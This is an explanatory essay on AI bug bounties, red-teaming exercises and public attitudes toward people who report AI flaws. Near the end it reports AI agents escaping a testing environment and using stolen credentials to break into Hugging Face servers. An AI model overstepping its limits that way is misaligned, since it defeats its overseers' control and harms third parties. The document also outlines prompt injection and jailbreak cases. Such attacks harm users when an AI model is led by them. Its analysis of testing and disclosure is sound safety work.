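All of these questions describe people who expose wrongdoing, so it is easy to sympathize with them. Real cases are often less clear. In October 2026, three fired OpenAI employees said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Voters who support protecting leakers in principle could still disagree about whether these three deserved protection.

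### Four people who find a flaw

Suppose a bounty hunter earns $5,000 by finding a jailbreak for a company that offered to pay for one. Most people would probably regard her as someone doing a job, though this is a guess, since none of the experiments varied permission. The profit motive counted heavily against Tom, but he had no permission, and this company had decided that the report was worth having. If she tests something the company has excluded and then demands payment, she looks more like the profiteer, and there is better reason to expect people to judge her harshly.

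Judging from the evidence on motive, people will probably be more lenient toward an academic who breaks a chatbot's terms of service to study it than toward someone who does the same thing for money. University researchers also rank high in surveys of whom the public trusts on AI. People may still think the academic acted wrongly, so whether most would approve is a guess. He would do well to avoid real users' conversations, since the sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected could both count against him. Which company he studies may matter less, but the companies Tom targeted were all fictitious, and people may have strong feelings about OpenAI or Google.

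It is harder to predict how people would judge a hobbyist who posts a jailbreak as soon as he finds it. Tom in the second study also published his flaw, but he did so in all of that study's stories, so we can't estimate how publication affected people's judgments. The hobbyist can't say that the company ignored him, so he has no claim to the sympathy that Heering's participants showed. If he posted it for attention, there is no evidence on how people view that motive. I can therefore only guess based on the danger of early publication, and most people may well disapprove once someone explains that danger to them. If a stranger then uses the jailbreak to cause harm, the results on financial losses suggest that people would want to punish the hobbyist more, even if they didn't think posting it was any more wrong than before.

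When the chatbot first gives Rita the drug recipe, she is a user who has stumbled on a harmful answer. Some recent evidence about AI covers this situation, but it concerns blame for the answer rather than opinions of people who report it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants considered scenarios involving manipulative chatbot answers. When the chatbot simulated authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user.

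People sometimes blame the user. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often faulted the person in the story for not understanding the AI's limits or for continuing to argue with it instead of leaving the conversation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to unintended harm, and a third of them assigned some of the fault to the AI. When told that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they often shifted the AI's share to the victim and the user.

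The evidence therefore moderately supports the idea that most people would blame the company for the recipe, while a minority would ask what Rita was doing. People would probably thank her for reporting it, but that is a guess. Her position is less clear once she pastes the same request into three rival chatbots, because she now expects a harmful answer and is trying to get one.

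## How bug bounties for AI systems work

A bug bounty gives outsiders who follow its terms the permission that Tom Smith and Rita lacked. Nearly all the evidence on bounties is about testing after release, though Anthropic has also used bounties to test safeguards before launch.

### From scope to publication

Suppose Amir, a student, is testing an AI agent that reads web pages and handles email. He finds that a sentence hidden on a web page can make the agent forward a user's messages to him. This is a *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read.

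Amir first checks the *scope*, the list of products and types of flaw that the bounty covers. If the agent isn't on the list, he may earn nothing, even for a serious flaw.

Amir then reads the *rules of engagement*, which limit how he may test. OpenAI's 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs for others, allowed researchers to use only their own accounts. Anyone who found other people's data had to stop testing, report the flaw immediately and delete all copies. Amir therefore opens two accounts and uses one to attack the other. Tom, who downloaded 100,000 customer records, would have broken rules like these even if the insurance company had run a bounty.

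Amir's submission describes the flaw and includes a *proof of concept*, a demonstration that the company's engineers can repeat. He has reason to hurry, because usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that slow repairs leave more people working without pay, because others keep finding the flaw independently until it is fixed.

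The next step is triage. At Google, security engineers judge each report's quality and the severity and impact of the flaw, then pass real problems to the responsible product teams. One report can lead to several repairs, but most reports lead to none, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

The severity rating largely determines the payment. OpenAI's 2024 rules started from Bugcrowd's standard scale but let the company change a rating at its sole discretion, and said it would explain any reduction. Google rates the importance of the target separately from the seriousness of the attack. Its published table lists only maximum payments, and reviewers can add bonuses for a good report or pay less if the attack works only under narrow conditions.

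The company then has to fix the flaw. In Sridhar and Ng's data from the bounty platform HackerOne, the median time to resolve a report was 52 days. After that, Amir may want to publish. OpenAI's 2024 rules required him to wait for permission, which the company aimed to give within 90 days of receiving the report. That was a target, so a finder who heard nothing on the ninety-first day still had no right to publish. HackerOne has disclosure guidelines of its own, but it encourages companies to post requirements that override them, according to HackerOne's *Is Public Disclosure Right For You?*

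### Why model behavior fits badly

Amir's prompt injection resembles an ordinary software vulnerability because someone gets data they shouldn't have and engineers can check whether it happened. Rita's jailbreak is harder to handle at almost every step.

A model's answers vary from one try to the next, which can make reported flaws hard to confirm. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires attacks that hijack a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). A reviewer could still reject a report that meets this standard. If an attack works exactly half the time and the reviewer tries it ten times, there is about a 38% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times.

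The 50% threshold also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. An attack that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 agents if it reached 1,000 of them. A jailbreak with the same success rate has an 88% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 20 tries (1 − 0.9^20). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the 50% rule for this reason. It also quotes program terms that allow less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show they aren't flukes. Some threshold is reasonable, since reviewers can't investigate every odd answer, but one that falls as the possible harm rises would make more sense than a single percentage.

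Severity is also harder to judge for AI systems than for ordinary software. A flaw that lets someone read a stranger's email is clearly bad. If a jailbreak produces a drug recipe, a reviewer has to know whether the recipe would work, how much it adds to what is in a library, and how many people could follow it. OpenAI won't pay for jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. Excluding rude language seems sensible, but two chemists could disagree about how easy a recipe is to find.

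OpenAI's 2024 rules excluded model safety problems from the security bounty because such problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction between a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs closing, and the potential for abuse, which is often part of a useful feature that the company wants to keep and protect against misuse.

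Suppose a company blocks Rita's exact wording with a filter. The model can still write the recipe, and someone who changes three words may get it. If the company pays that person too, it could pay repeatedly for one underlying weakness. If it treats the new wording as a duplicate, people have no financial reason to report that the filter failed.

Companies have partly solved these problems by paying for a much narrower kind of jailbreak. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), entrants had to find one prompt that, in a new chat, would get the model to answer five set biology questions without triggering the moderation system. Reviewers can score such a test far more easily than an open-ended claim that a model is unsafe. But the result covers only one area of danger, so a model that passes could still give harmful answers in others.

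### Security, safety and bias bounties

If an agent misunderstands a request and deletes a user's files, it has done harm without any break-in. A safety bounty could cover that flaw, but a security bounty would not. The distinction isn't always that clear, and OpenAI's reviewers may move a report from one program to the other.

A *bias bounty* pays for evidence that a system treats some groups of people worse than others. One bad answer is rarely enough, because bias is a pattern across many cases. Someone who suspects that a hiring tool disfavors older applicants would have to submit many pairs of applications that differ only in age.

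In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that AI developers try offering bounties for finding bias and safety problems. Twitter ran an early bias bounty in 2021 on software it had used to crop photos. The company published the code, gave entrants about a week, and offered a first prize of $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the software tended to favor faces altered to look younger, slimmer or lighter-skinned.

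Entrants could run the cropping software themselves as often as they liked, which helped them look for statistical patterns. People who test today's leading chatbots usually have to use the company's product and cannot see inside the model. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google programs compared below lists bias among the things it pays for.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

OpenAI pays its largest rewards for security flaws. It launched its bug bounty in April 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023), and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*).

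OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards again in November 2026, bringing the maximum to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026). Critical vulnerabilities in core products such as ChatGPT now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. Exceptional ones can still earn a base of $100,000, and bonuses make up the other $72,000 of the maximum. OpenAI pays more for high-quality reports and for repeated participation, which it rewards through five loyalty tiers. It also offers temporary bonus pools for testing new features.

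For most participants, the changes to awards below the maximum matter more. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI is also applying the new ranges to reports still awaiting an award and topping up awards from the 30 days before the announcement. People who report flaws often have to disclose them before a company decides how much to pay, and applying the increase retroactively gives them some reason to trust that the amount will be fair.

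Anthropic's security bounty covers its infrastructure and code, but not jailbreaks, harmful content or hallucinations (false statements by a model). Anthropic asks people to report those problems by email. In May 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting new reports through its separate vulnerability disclosure program and directed people to the bounty instead.

The three companies have other programs for flaws specific to AI:

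| Program | Pays for | Main exclusions | Who may take part | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks | Anyone | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | Other kinds of flaw | Accepted applicants who sign a secrecy agreement | $50,000 |
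| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Security vulnerabilities, narrow jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign a secrecy agreement | $35,000 |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of user data, theft of models | Jailbreaks, alignment problems, hallucinations | Anyone | $30,000 with bonuses |

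The public programs mostly exclude jailbreaks, and the programs that pay for jailbreaks admit only approved applicants. If Rita's chatbots came from these three companies, she would almost certainly earn nothing, because her jailbreak is about drugs, which the biology-focused jailbreak bounties do not cover. OpenAI might consider it if she could show a direct path to user harm and propose a specific fix, but she is a translator and would not know how to fix a language model.

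OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, and a report must describe a consistently reproducible, high-severity problem and recommend clear steps to address it. The top security payment is now about 23 times as high. The gap may exist because security vulnerabilities are much easier to verify, but it also gives skilled people who could look for either kind of flaw a strong reason to choose security.

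OpenAI ran private bounties on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, then opened a temporary one for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with a $25,000 prize. In July 2026, it made the GPT-5.5 bounty permanent, doubled the reward and extended it to GPT-5.6 and future models (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience.

Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty on its released models, then offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it hadn't yet deployed. A later round, also held before release, offered up to $25,000 to people who could defeat a new version of its *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters that screen for information on dangerous weapons, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The current program, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, covers deployed systems and is open all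 year. Accepted participants get free access to a version of the newest model with its filters in place, so they don't have to pay for thousands of test prompts.

By the time Google announced its AI bug bounty program in October 2025, it had paid more than $430,000 for reports of vulnerabilities in AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The highest base payment is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Payments depend on the product, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in the note-taking tool NotebookLM.

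Google's bug bounty officially excludes prompt injections, but the company pays when one makes an AI product take a harmful action or leak private data. Amir's attack would probably qualify because it exposes a user's messages. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the feedback function in its products, which offers no reward.

Typical payments are far below the advertised maximums. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's security awards averaged about $591 and its first safety awards were $500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the safety program had rewarded six reports by mid-2026, and recent awards averaged $250, the minimum. The post's author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also considers it possible that few people knew about the program or that OpenAI interpreted the rules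 narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected and why.

### What higher payments buy

Sridhar and Ng studied programs on HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020, using more than 3,800 monthly observations of individual programs. The programs had received over 50,000 valid reports in total. The study is some of the best evidence on how payment affects bug bounty programs, though it did not cover AI models.

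Researchers have estimated the price elasticity of supply for bug reports, which is the percentage by which valid reports increase when payments rise by 1%. At the median it was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a company that raised its bounties by 10% could expect only 1% to 2% more valid reports. In their main models, doubling the bounty added about half a valid report a month to a program, and the median program received four.

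Hackers respond only weakly to higher bounties, so they seem to have motives besides money, such as gaining experience, building a reputation or helping people. Sridhar and Ng conclude that companies with small budgets can still benefit from bounties. That conclusion favors HackerOne, Ng's employer, although the weak response also suggests that HackerOne's customers would gain little from paying more.

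Valid reports also became less frequent as programs aged, presumably because people find the easy flaws first. In a model that allows for permanent differences between programs, a program at the 75th percentile for age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, or about one fewer monthly report for every eight months of age. In the main models without that adjustment, the effect was about a sixth as large and not statistically significant, so the exact rate is doubtful.

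The decline in reports as a program ages may be weaker for AI companies, because they keep releasing new models and features. Sridhar and Ng suggest that a program can offset the decline by adding new code for people to test. A falling number of reports would also be hard to interpret, since the product could be safer or the remaining flaws could be harder to find.

The HackerOne study's data did not include reliable measures of severity, which is an important gap. If higher payments led people to submit better reports but not many more of them, Sridhar and Ng would have missed most of the benefit.

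Wang and colleagues, who are affiliated with Google, looked for that benefit after the company changed its rewards in July 2024. Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 but left the lowest tier unchanged. The researchers examined 957 vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024.

The total rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but a stricter test that looked for a jump when the rewards changed could not rule out chance. Flaws affecting the most important systems rose by three a month, a much clearer increase that passed the stricter test. Wang and colleagues found no significant increase in any type of flaw in two other Google programs that hadn't changed their rewards.

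For flaws of high or critical severity, the average payment rose by 230% and the number reported each month rose by 55%, from 9.9 to 15.3. Dividing 55 by 230 gives an elasticity of 0.24, not far above the HackerOne estimate. For reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good, the elasticity was 1.34, so their number rose by a larger percentage than the payments did. For flaws in the most important systems, the elasticity was 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4. That response was almost certainly strong, but its size is very uncertain.

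After rewards rose, about as many new people joined each month as before, but they included a small group who found far more flaws than earlier newcomers had. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants are either professionals, who choose targets partly by the pay, or people who come across a flaw while using a product. Once the reward is enough to make writing a report worthwhile, raising it makes little difference to the second group.

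If the same is true of AI, OpenAI's November increase will mainly attract skilled security researchers. It will do little to bring in people like Rita, who find flaws by accident and need an easy reporting process more than a six-figure prize. Nobody appears to have measured how people respond to higher payments for reports of harmful model behavior.

### AI-written reports and the cost of triage

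Rewards also attract people who have found nothing. Writing a convincing false report used to take some knowledge and effort, but a chatbot can now produce one in a minute, with technical vocabulary and a made-up vulnerability. An engineer then has to work out whether the vulnerability is real.

AI-generated "slop" reports greatly increased the load on reviewers in 2025, sometimes to a critical degree, according to Wang and colleagues, who ended their study period in 2024 partly to avoid this change. The problem continued in 2026. In July, GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google froze its bounty for open-source software the same year.

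A flood of reports can be very damaging even when some of them are good. Suppose that checking each report takes an engineer two hours.

| | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 200 | 2,000 |
| Valid reports | 20 | 40 |
| Total hours of triage | 400 | 4,000 |
| Hours per valid report | 20 | 100 |

The company now learns of twice as many flaws but needs ten times the staff to find them. The additional 20 valid reports took 3,600 hours, or 180 hours each. If an engineer costs $60 an hour, the cost of triage per valid report rises from $1,200 to $6,000, many times the average award that Quinn reported for OpenAI. The company might then find more flaws by paying its engineers to look for them.

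A quick first check would save time. If engineers spent ten minutes on each of the 2,000 reports and correctly discarded 1,500 false ones, they would spend 333 hours on the first check and 1,000 hours on the remaining 500 reports, or about 33 hours for each of the 40 real flaws. But if the check also discarded ten of the real flaws, they would spend about 44 hours for each one they confirmed, and the ten people whose valid reports were rejected might be less willing to report the next flaw privately.

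Making a program private also reduces the number of reports by limiting who can submit them. Sridhar and Ng report that public programs on HackerOne attracted 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. That was before chatbots could write reports, and the difference may well be larger now. A company that goes private has fewer invalid reports to sort through, but it no longer hears from most of the people who use its products.

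The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that AI could also do some of the sorting, though Wang and colleagues consider it an open question how well this works. Companies shouldn't reject every report that an AI helped write, because the same tools can find real vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, in an effort the company calls its Defense Factory.

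### What bounties tell the public

A bounty alerts a company to flaws its staff have missed and gives finders a reason to report them privately. It has these benefits even if no one else learns what was found. As a tool of governance, however, a bounty should also help outsiders judge whether the company's products are safe, and the evidence on that is much less encouraging.

Some information about bug bounties does become public. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that OpenAI rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026. The total shows that outsiders found many flaws that needed attention, but not how serious they were, how long they stayed open or how many reports OpenAI rejected.

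The company's power to set the scope matters even more. If a company pays only for prompt injections, its count of rewarded flaws will include no jailbreaks, even if people have found many. It could truthfully announce that its bounty had uncovered no serious jailbreak, and readers who didn't check the terms might think its safeguards were strong. People can still report excluded flaws by email or through feedback buttons, but nobody outside the company can count those reports.

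Companies have legitimate reasons to limit a bounty's scope. If a bounty paid for every bad answer, it would draw an enormous number of reports, and reviewers would have no fair way to price them. But the company whose product is being tested decides what to exclude. An independent panel could review those exclusions, much as Cattell and colleagues want a panel to settle disputes over what counts as a flaw.

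Secrecy terms limit what the public can learn from the jailbreak programs. Participants in Anthropic's program may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's permission to disclose any details about the model they tested or any jailbreak, even one the company has already resolved. Anthropic may publish the data participants submit. OpenAI's secrecy agreement for the GPT-5.5 program covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

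Signing such an agreement arguably makes an independent finder a second party. The arrangement is close to hiring expert testers, except that the company pays only for success. It also removes the threat of publication. If Anthropic left a reported jailbreak open for a year, the participant who found it could not warn anyone without breaking the agreement.

The case for some secrecy is strong when a bounty covers biological weapons. A working jailbreak could help someone cause mass harm, and publishing the test questions would let a developer train a model to refuse them without making it safer in general. Neither argument applies to figures such as how many people took part, how many universal jailbreaks they found and how long the company took to block them.

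Without those figures, the public is hardly better informed than if the private programs didn't exist. An unclaimed $50,000 prize could mean that a model is very hard to jailbreak, that the company admitted too few people, or that the best jailbreakers refused to sign the secrecy agreement. Most of Verasight's respondents wanted companies to publish their safety test results, but a bounty covered by a secrecy agreement doesn't give the public a right to see them. In the 2016 survey, most people said a bounty wouldn't affect what they bought. If that is still true, companies also have little commercial reason to volunteer the results.

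## How external red-teaming works

In a red-teaming exercise, an organizer chooses the testers, gives them a set time and tells them what kinds of harm to look for. The organizer therefore learns about failed attempts as well as successful ones, whereas a company that runs a bug bounty pays whoever finds something and hears mostly about successes. Most of the contracted work described here took place before a model's release or on internal models, but the public events of 2023 and 2024 used models already in production.

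### From a list of harms to a list of fixes

Most red-teaming of generative AI follows four steps, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a study by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. Organizers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyze the results so that the developer can reduce the problems and test later models. Choices at each step affect what the exercise can find.

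Before recruiting testers, the organizer must decide what counts as a failure. In a 2024 exercise in the United States, testers tried to get a meal-planning system to give harmful food advice. Suggesting a peanut sauce to someone who has mentioned a peanut allergy is clearly a failure, but suggesting a very salty soup is harder to judge, so testers and graders need written rules. Some critics say in-house teams prefer the developer's own categories of harm to the ones users would choose.

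The failures that red-teaming is likely to find depend on who is recruited. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. With so many languages and so few people, some languages probably had only one or two testers.

The organizer then gives testers access. OpenAI's testers worked in four phases from March to June 2024, using an internal tool for the first three and the full iPhone app for the last. Testing the app matters because it can have flaws that the model alone does not. The work continued after GPT-4o's public launch in May, and outside testers were still examining the version for software developers when OpenAI wrote its report.

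Attacking a chatbot mostly means typing a request, reading the answer and adjusting the next request, though some teams use software to generate requests in bulk. Singh and colleagues note that practitioners use the word "attack" both for malicious acts, such as breaking into a system, and for any test under unusual conditions. Some people with red-teaming experience in the military or computer security told the researchers that prompting alone leaves out much of the practice. A traditional red team would also examine the organization, such as whether anyone reads the safety alerts at night.

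Testers need to record the whole conversation, the version of the model and every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones.

Graders then decide which conversations are real failures. Suppose two graders each mark 30% of the conversations as failures, and they agree on 80% of all conversations. Two people who each marked 30% at random would agree on 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. With a kappa that low, the organizer should clarify the grading rules before using the grades to compare two models.

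The developer usually decides what to fix. It can retrain the model, add a filter, restrict a feature, postpone the release or accept the risk. Testers should then repeat their attacks with some variations, because a filter may stop only the original wording. Someone also has to decide what to publish, because attackers could copy the prompts from a full transcript. The public can learn a good deal from the number of failures for each type of harm, which is of little use to attackers.

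### Contracted testers, government institutes and public events

OpenAI has given outside evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4, and describes the work as open-ended testing in which the teams apply their own methods. Topics tested for GPT-5 included deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company listed its outside testers as the American and British government institutes, the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) and the versions it was considering for launch.

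Contracted evaluators can see much more than customers can. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). This access helps testers interpret refusals. When a model with its safeguards on won't help with an attack, testers can't tell from the refusal alone whether the model is unable to help or its safeguards are stopping it.

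Some of this work isn't tied to any product. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, along with private information on how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release something. The exercise may find dangers in models that the public never sees, but it isn't designed to find problems that arise when millions of people use a product.

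Government institutes test mainly for dangers to national security, and they need the developer's cooperation to see a model before release. In June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order on pre-release testing that pollsters had asked about in the spring. Under the order, the government asks developers for about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, instead describes up to 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, who also receive it before release.

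| | Contracted experts and evaluators | Government institutes | Public events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Often deep, including unreleased models, private records and the model's written reasoning | Early access to unreleased models | Usually only a testing interface, for a few hours or weeks |
| Independence | The developer grants the access and may have to approve publication | No need to please the developer commercially, but they answer to politicians | Participants owe the developer nothing, but organizers may need its cooperation |
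| Coverage | A few dangers in depth | Mainly national security | Many backgrounds, languages and everyday harms, in less depth |

Contracted evaluators are second parties, though news reports and the companies often call them third parties. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the work. METR disclosed both facts at the top of the post, which helps readers judge it, but they still can't know what it would have contained without the approval requirement.

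None of the three forms can replace the others. A translator at a public event might notice that a chatbot gives careless medical answers in Portuguese, but she couldn't find out whether an unreleased model hides its reasoning. Of the three, public events come closest to including people like Rita.

### What happens at a public event

The best-known public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people each had 50 minutes at a laptop to try to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave. That is at most about 1,800 hours of testing, divided among eight developers' models and many kinds of harm. Specialists later spent longer than that on Fable 5 alone. DEF CON added a large number of testers who didn't do this for a living.

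*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three later exercises, all held in late 2024, and proposes them as a model for governments. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized each one with a public body.

Anyone aged 18 or over who lived in the United States could join the first exercise, held online in September and October as part of a pilot by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The organizers enrolled 457 people. They had particularly invited applications from lawyers, ethicists, data scientists, policymakers, and AI and security specialists. Participants tried to produce as many rule-breaking results as possible from three language models in three scenarios. They tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, false information or nonsensical plans from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide.

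Spoilers are useful as a test because almost anyone can recognize one, whereas judging a weapon recipe takes an expert, and because publishing the results endangers nobody. The disadvantage is that a model could be very good at withholding the end of a film and still give out instructions for a bomb.

Rewarding participants for the number of failures they find can also encourage them to repeat one successful request with small changes instead of looking for a different weakness. A thousand recorded failures could then come from a dozen flaws, so organizers have to group the results by underlying flaw before they report how many problems there are.

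The second exercise took place in person from October 24 to 26 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. Humane Intelligence chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers in the online event, about 7% of those who had enrolled. They split into two teams and attacked office software from four companies, including a tool that generates video from text and one that answers questions about documents. They tested for six categories of risk from a NIST framework and judged how useful the framework was for this kind of work.

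The first event was open to everyone so that ordinary users could take part. Selecting people by score gives a company strong attackers for three days, but it may exclude many of those users. For example, a nurse who found one dangerous answer about diet would have lost her place to someone who found forty spoilers.

For the third exercise, Humane Intelligence worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Participants from nine countries, some in person and some online, looked for cultural bias in their own languages. The advantage of public participation is clearest here, because a tester in California may not recognize a stereotype that is obvious in Jakarta or Seoul. The exercise also produced data for building automated tests, which Singapore's government is pursuing.

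Kennedy and colleagues conclude that public red-teaming exercises can produce meaningful results and that most places where people develop AI could run them. But their short paper doesn't report how many attacks succeeded or how often the systems failed, or compare the results with what an in-house team had found in the same products. Several authors work for Humane Intelligence and one for the Singaporean authority, so they were assessing their own events. The paper is good evidence that hundreds of people will take part in public red-teaming, but it does little to show that they find flaws companies miss.

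It also contains no data on what participants thought of the exercise or whether their trust in AI changed afterward. No survey of participants in these events appears to have measured either. Singh and colleagues, who attended as researchers, judged that public events help teach people how to live with generative AI while remembering how it fails, but they did not measure this effect.

Taking part in a red-teaming event may lower trust in a chatbot among people who break it in ten minutes, and raise it more than is warranted among people who try for an hour and fail. An organizer could measure the effect fairly cheaply by asking all applicants the same questions before and after the event. If there are more applicants than places, the organizer could fill the places by lottery and compare those who got in with those who didn't. Without that comparison, a change in trust might be due to that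 week's news rather than the event.

Singh and colleagues instead criticize the events for inviting the public only to test systems that companies have already built. Participants can object to how a chatbot behaves, but they had no say in whether to build it or for whom. Those who wanted that say may leave dissatisfied however many flaws they find.

### The charge of false reassurance

Critics suspect that red-teaming reassures the public more than it informs it. Michael Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether red-teaming was a silver bullet or security theater, and Kennedy and colleagues, who want much more of it, agree that it is no silver bullet. The criticism assumes that developers set the scope, that there is no shared standard, and that companies withhold the results. If all three are true, a company can reassure the public by announcing that outsiders have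 tested its model while telling it almost nothing else.

External red-teaming can be limited in scope. In one of the assessments that OpenAI and METR agreed to in November 2026, METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run and the agreed access. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, warns that customers can mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

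Defenders can reply that every test needs limits, and that a company can still get unwelcome results if it lets outsiders choose their methods. That reply is fair where the outsiders may publish what they find. Public events can also get around the problem, because their organizers can choose to test for harms that no developer would have listed. But the four companies at CAMLIS had applied to take part, so a company with something to hide could have stayed away.

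External red-teaming also lacks a shared standard. A company that brings in six specialists for four months and one that hires two people for an afternoon can both truthfully say that outsiders red-teamed their model. Testers at CAMLIS were still working out whether NIST's list of risks could be used for such an exercise.

One argument against standardizing red-teaming too much is that developers could train their models to pass a fixed set of attacks, and different methods find different flaws. This is a reason to vary the attacks, but companies should still report how many people tested the model, for how many hours and with what access, so that readers can tell a four-month test from one that took an afternoon.

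Companies can limit what outside evaluators publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* decided which private information it could disclose. Secrecy sometimes protects the public, for example when a tester finds a working jailbreak for biological weapons. Some evaluators have negotiated better terms. Under Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms address much of the objection to withholding results, but they cover only one evaluator at one company.

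Even a fully published test can reassure people too much if it found nothing. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of 1,000 failures in a row (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). When a large number of attempts all fail, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If users then make a million attempts similar to the 1,000 in the test, up to about 3,000 could succeed.

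That calculation also assumes that the testers tried the same kinds of attacks as the people who come later. Someone with a new idea may succeed on the first attempt. The dispute over Fable 5 arose even though extensive testing had found no universal jailbreak. A company that reports no successful attacks should also report how many attacks were tried and what they covered.

The three premises hold up fairly well, but they don't quite establish the charge that red-teaming gives the public false comfort. The charge also requires that people hear about red-teaming and feel reassured by it, and pollsters don't appear to have asked about this. Most people may never learn that a model was red-teamed. Lawmakers and business customers are more likely to read announcements about red-teaming, so they may be at greater risk of false comfort.

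Like a bounty, red-teaming can make users safer even if the results are never published. The critics' case is strongest when a company publicly cites a secret test as evidence that its product is safe or that regulation is unnecessary.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

The October 2026 dispute over OpenAI's three fired employees also raised the question of how freely a company's staff can talk to an outside evaluator. It began with an incident OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

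About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Balesni had also worked on it, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that the three fired employees had shown a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company also denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

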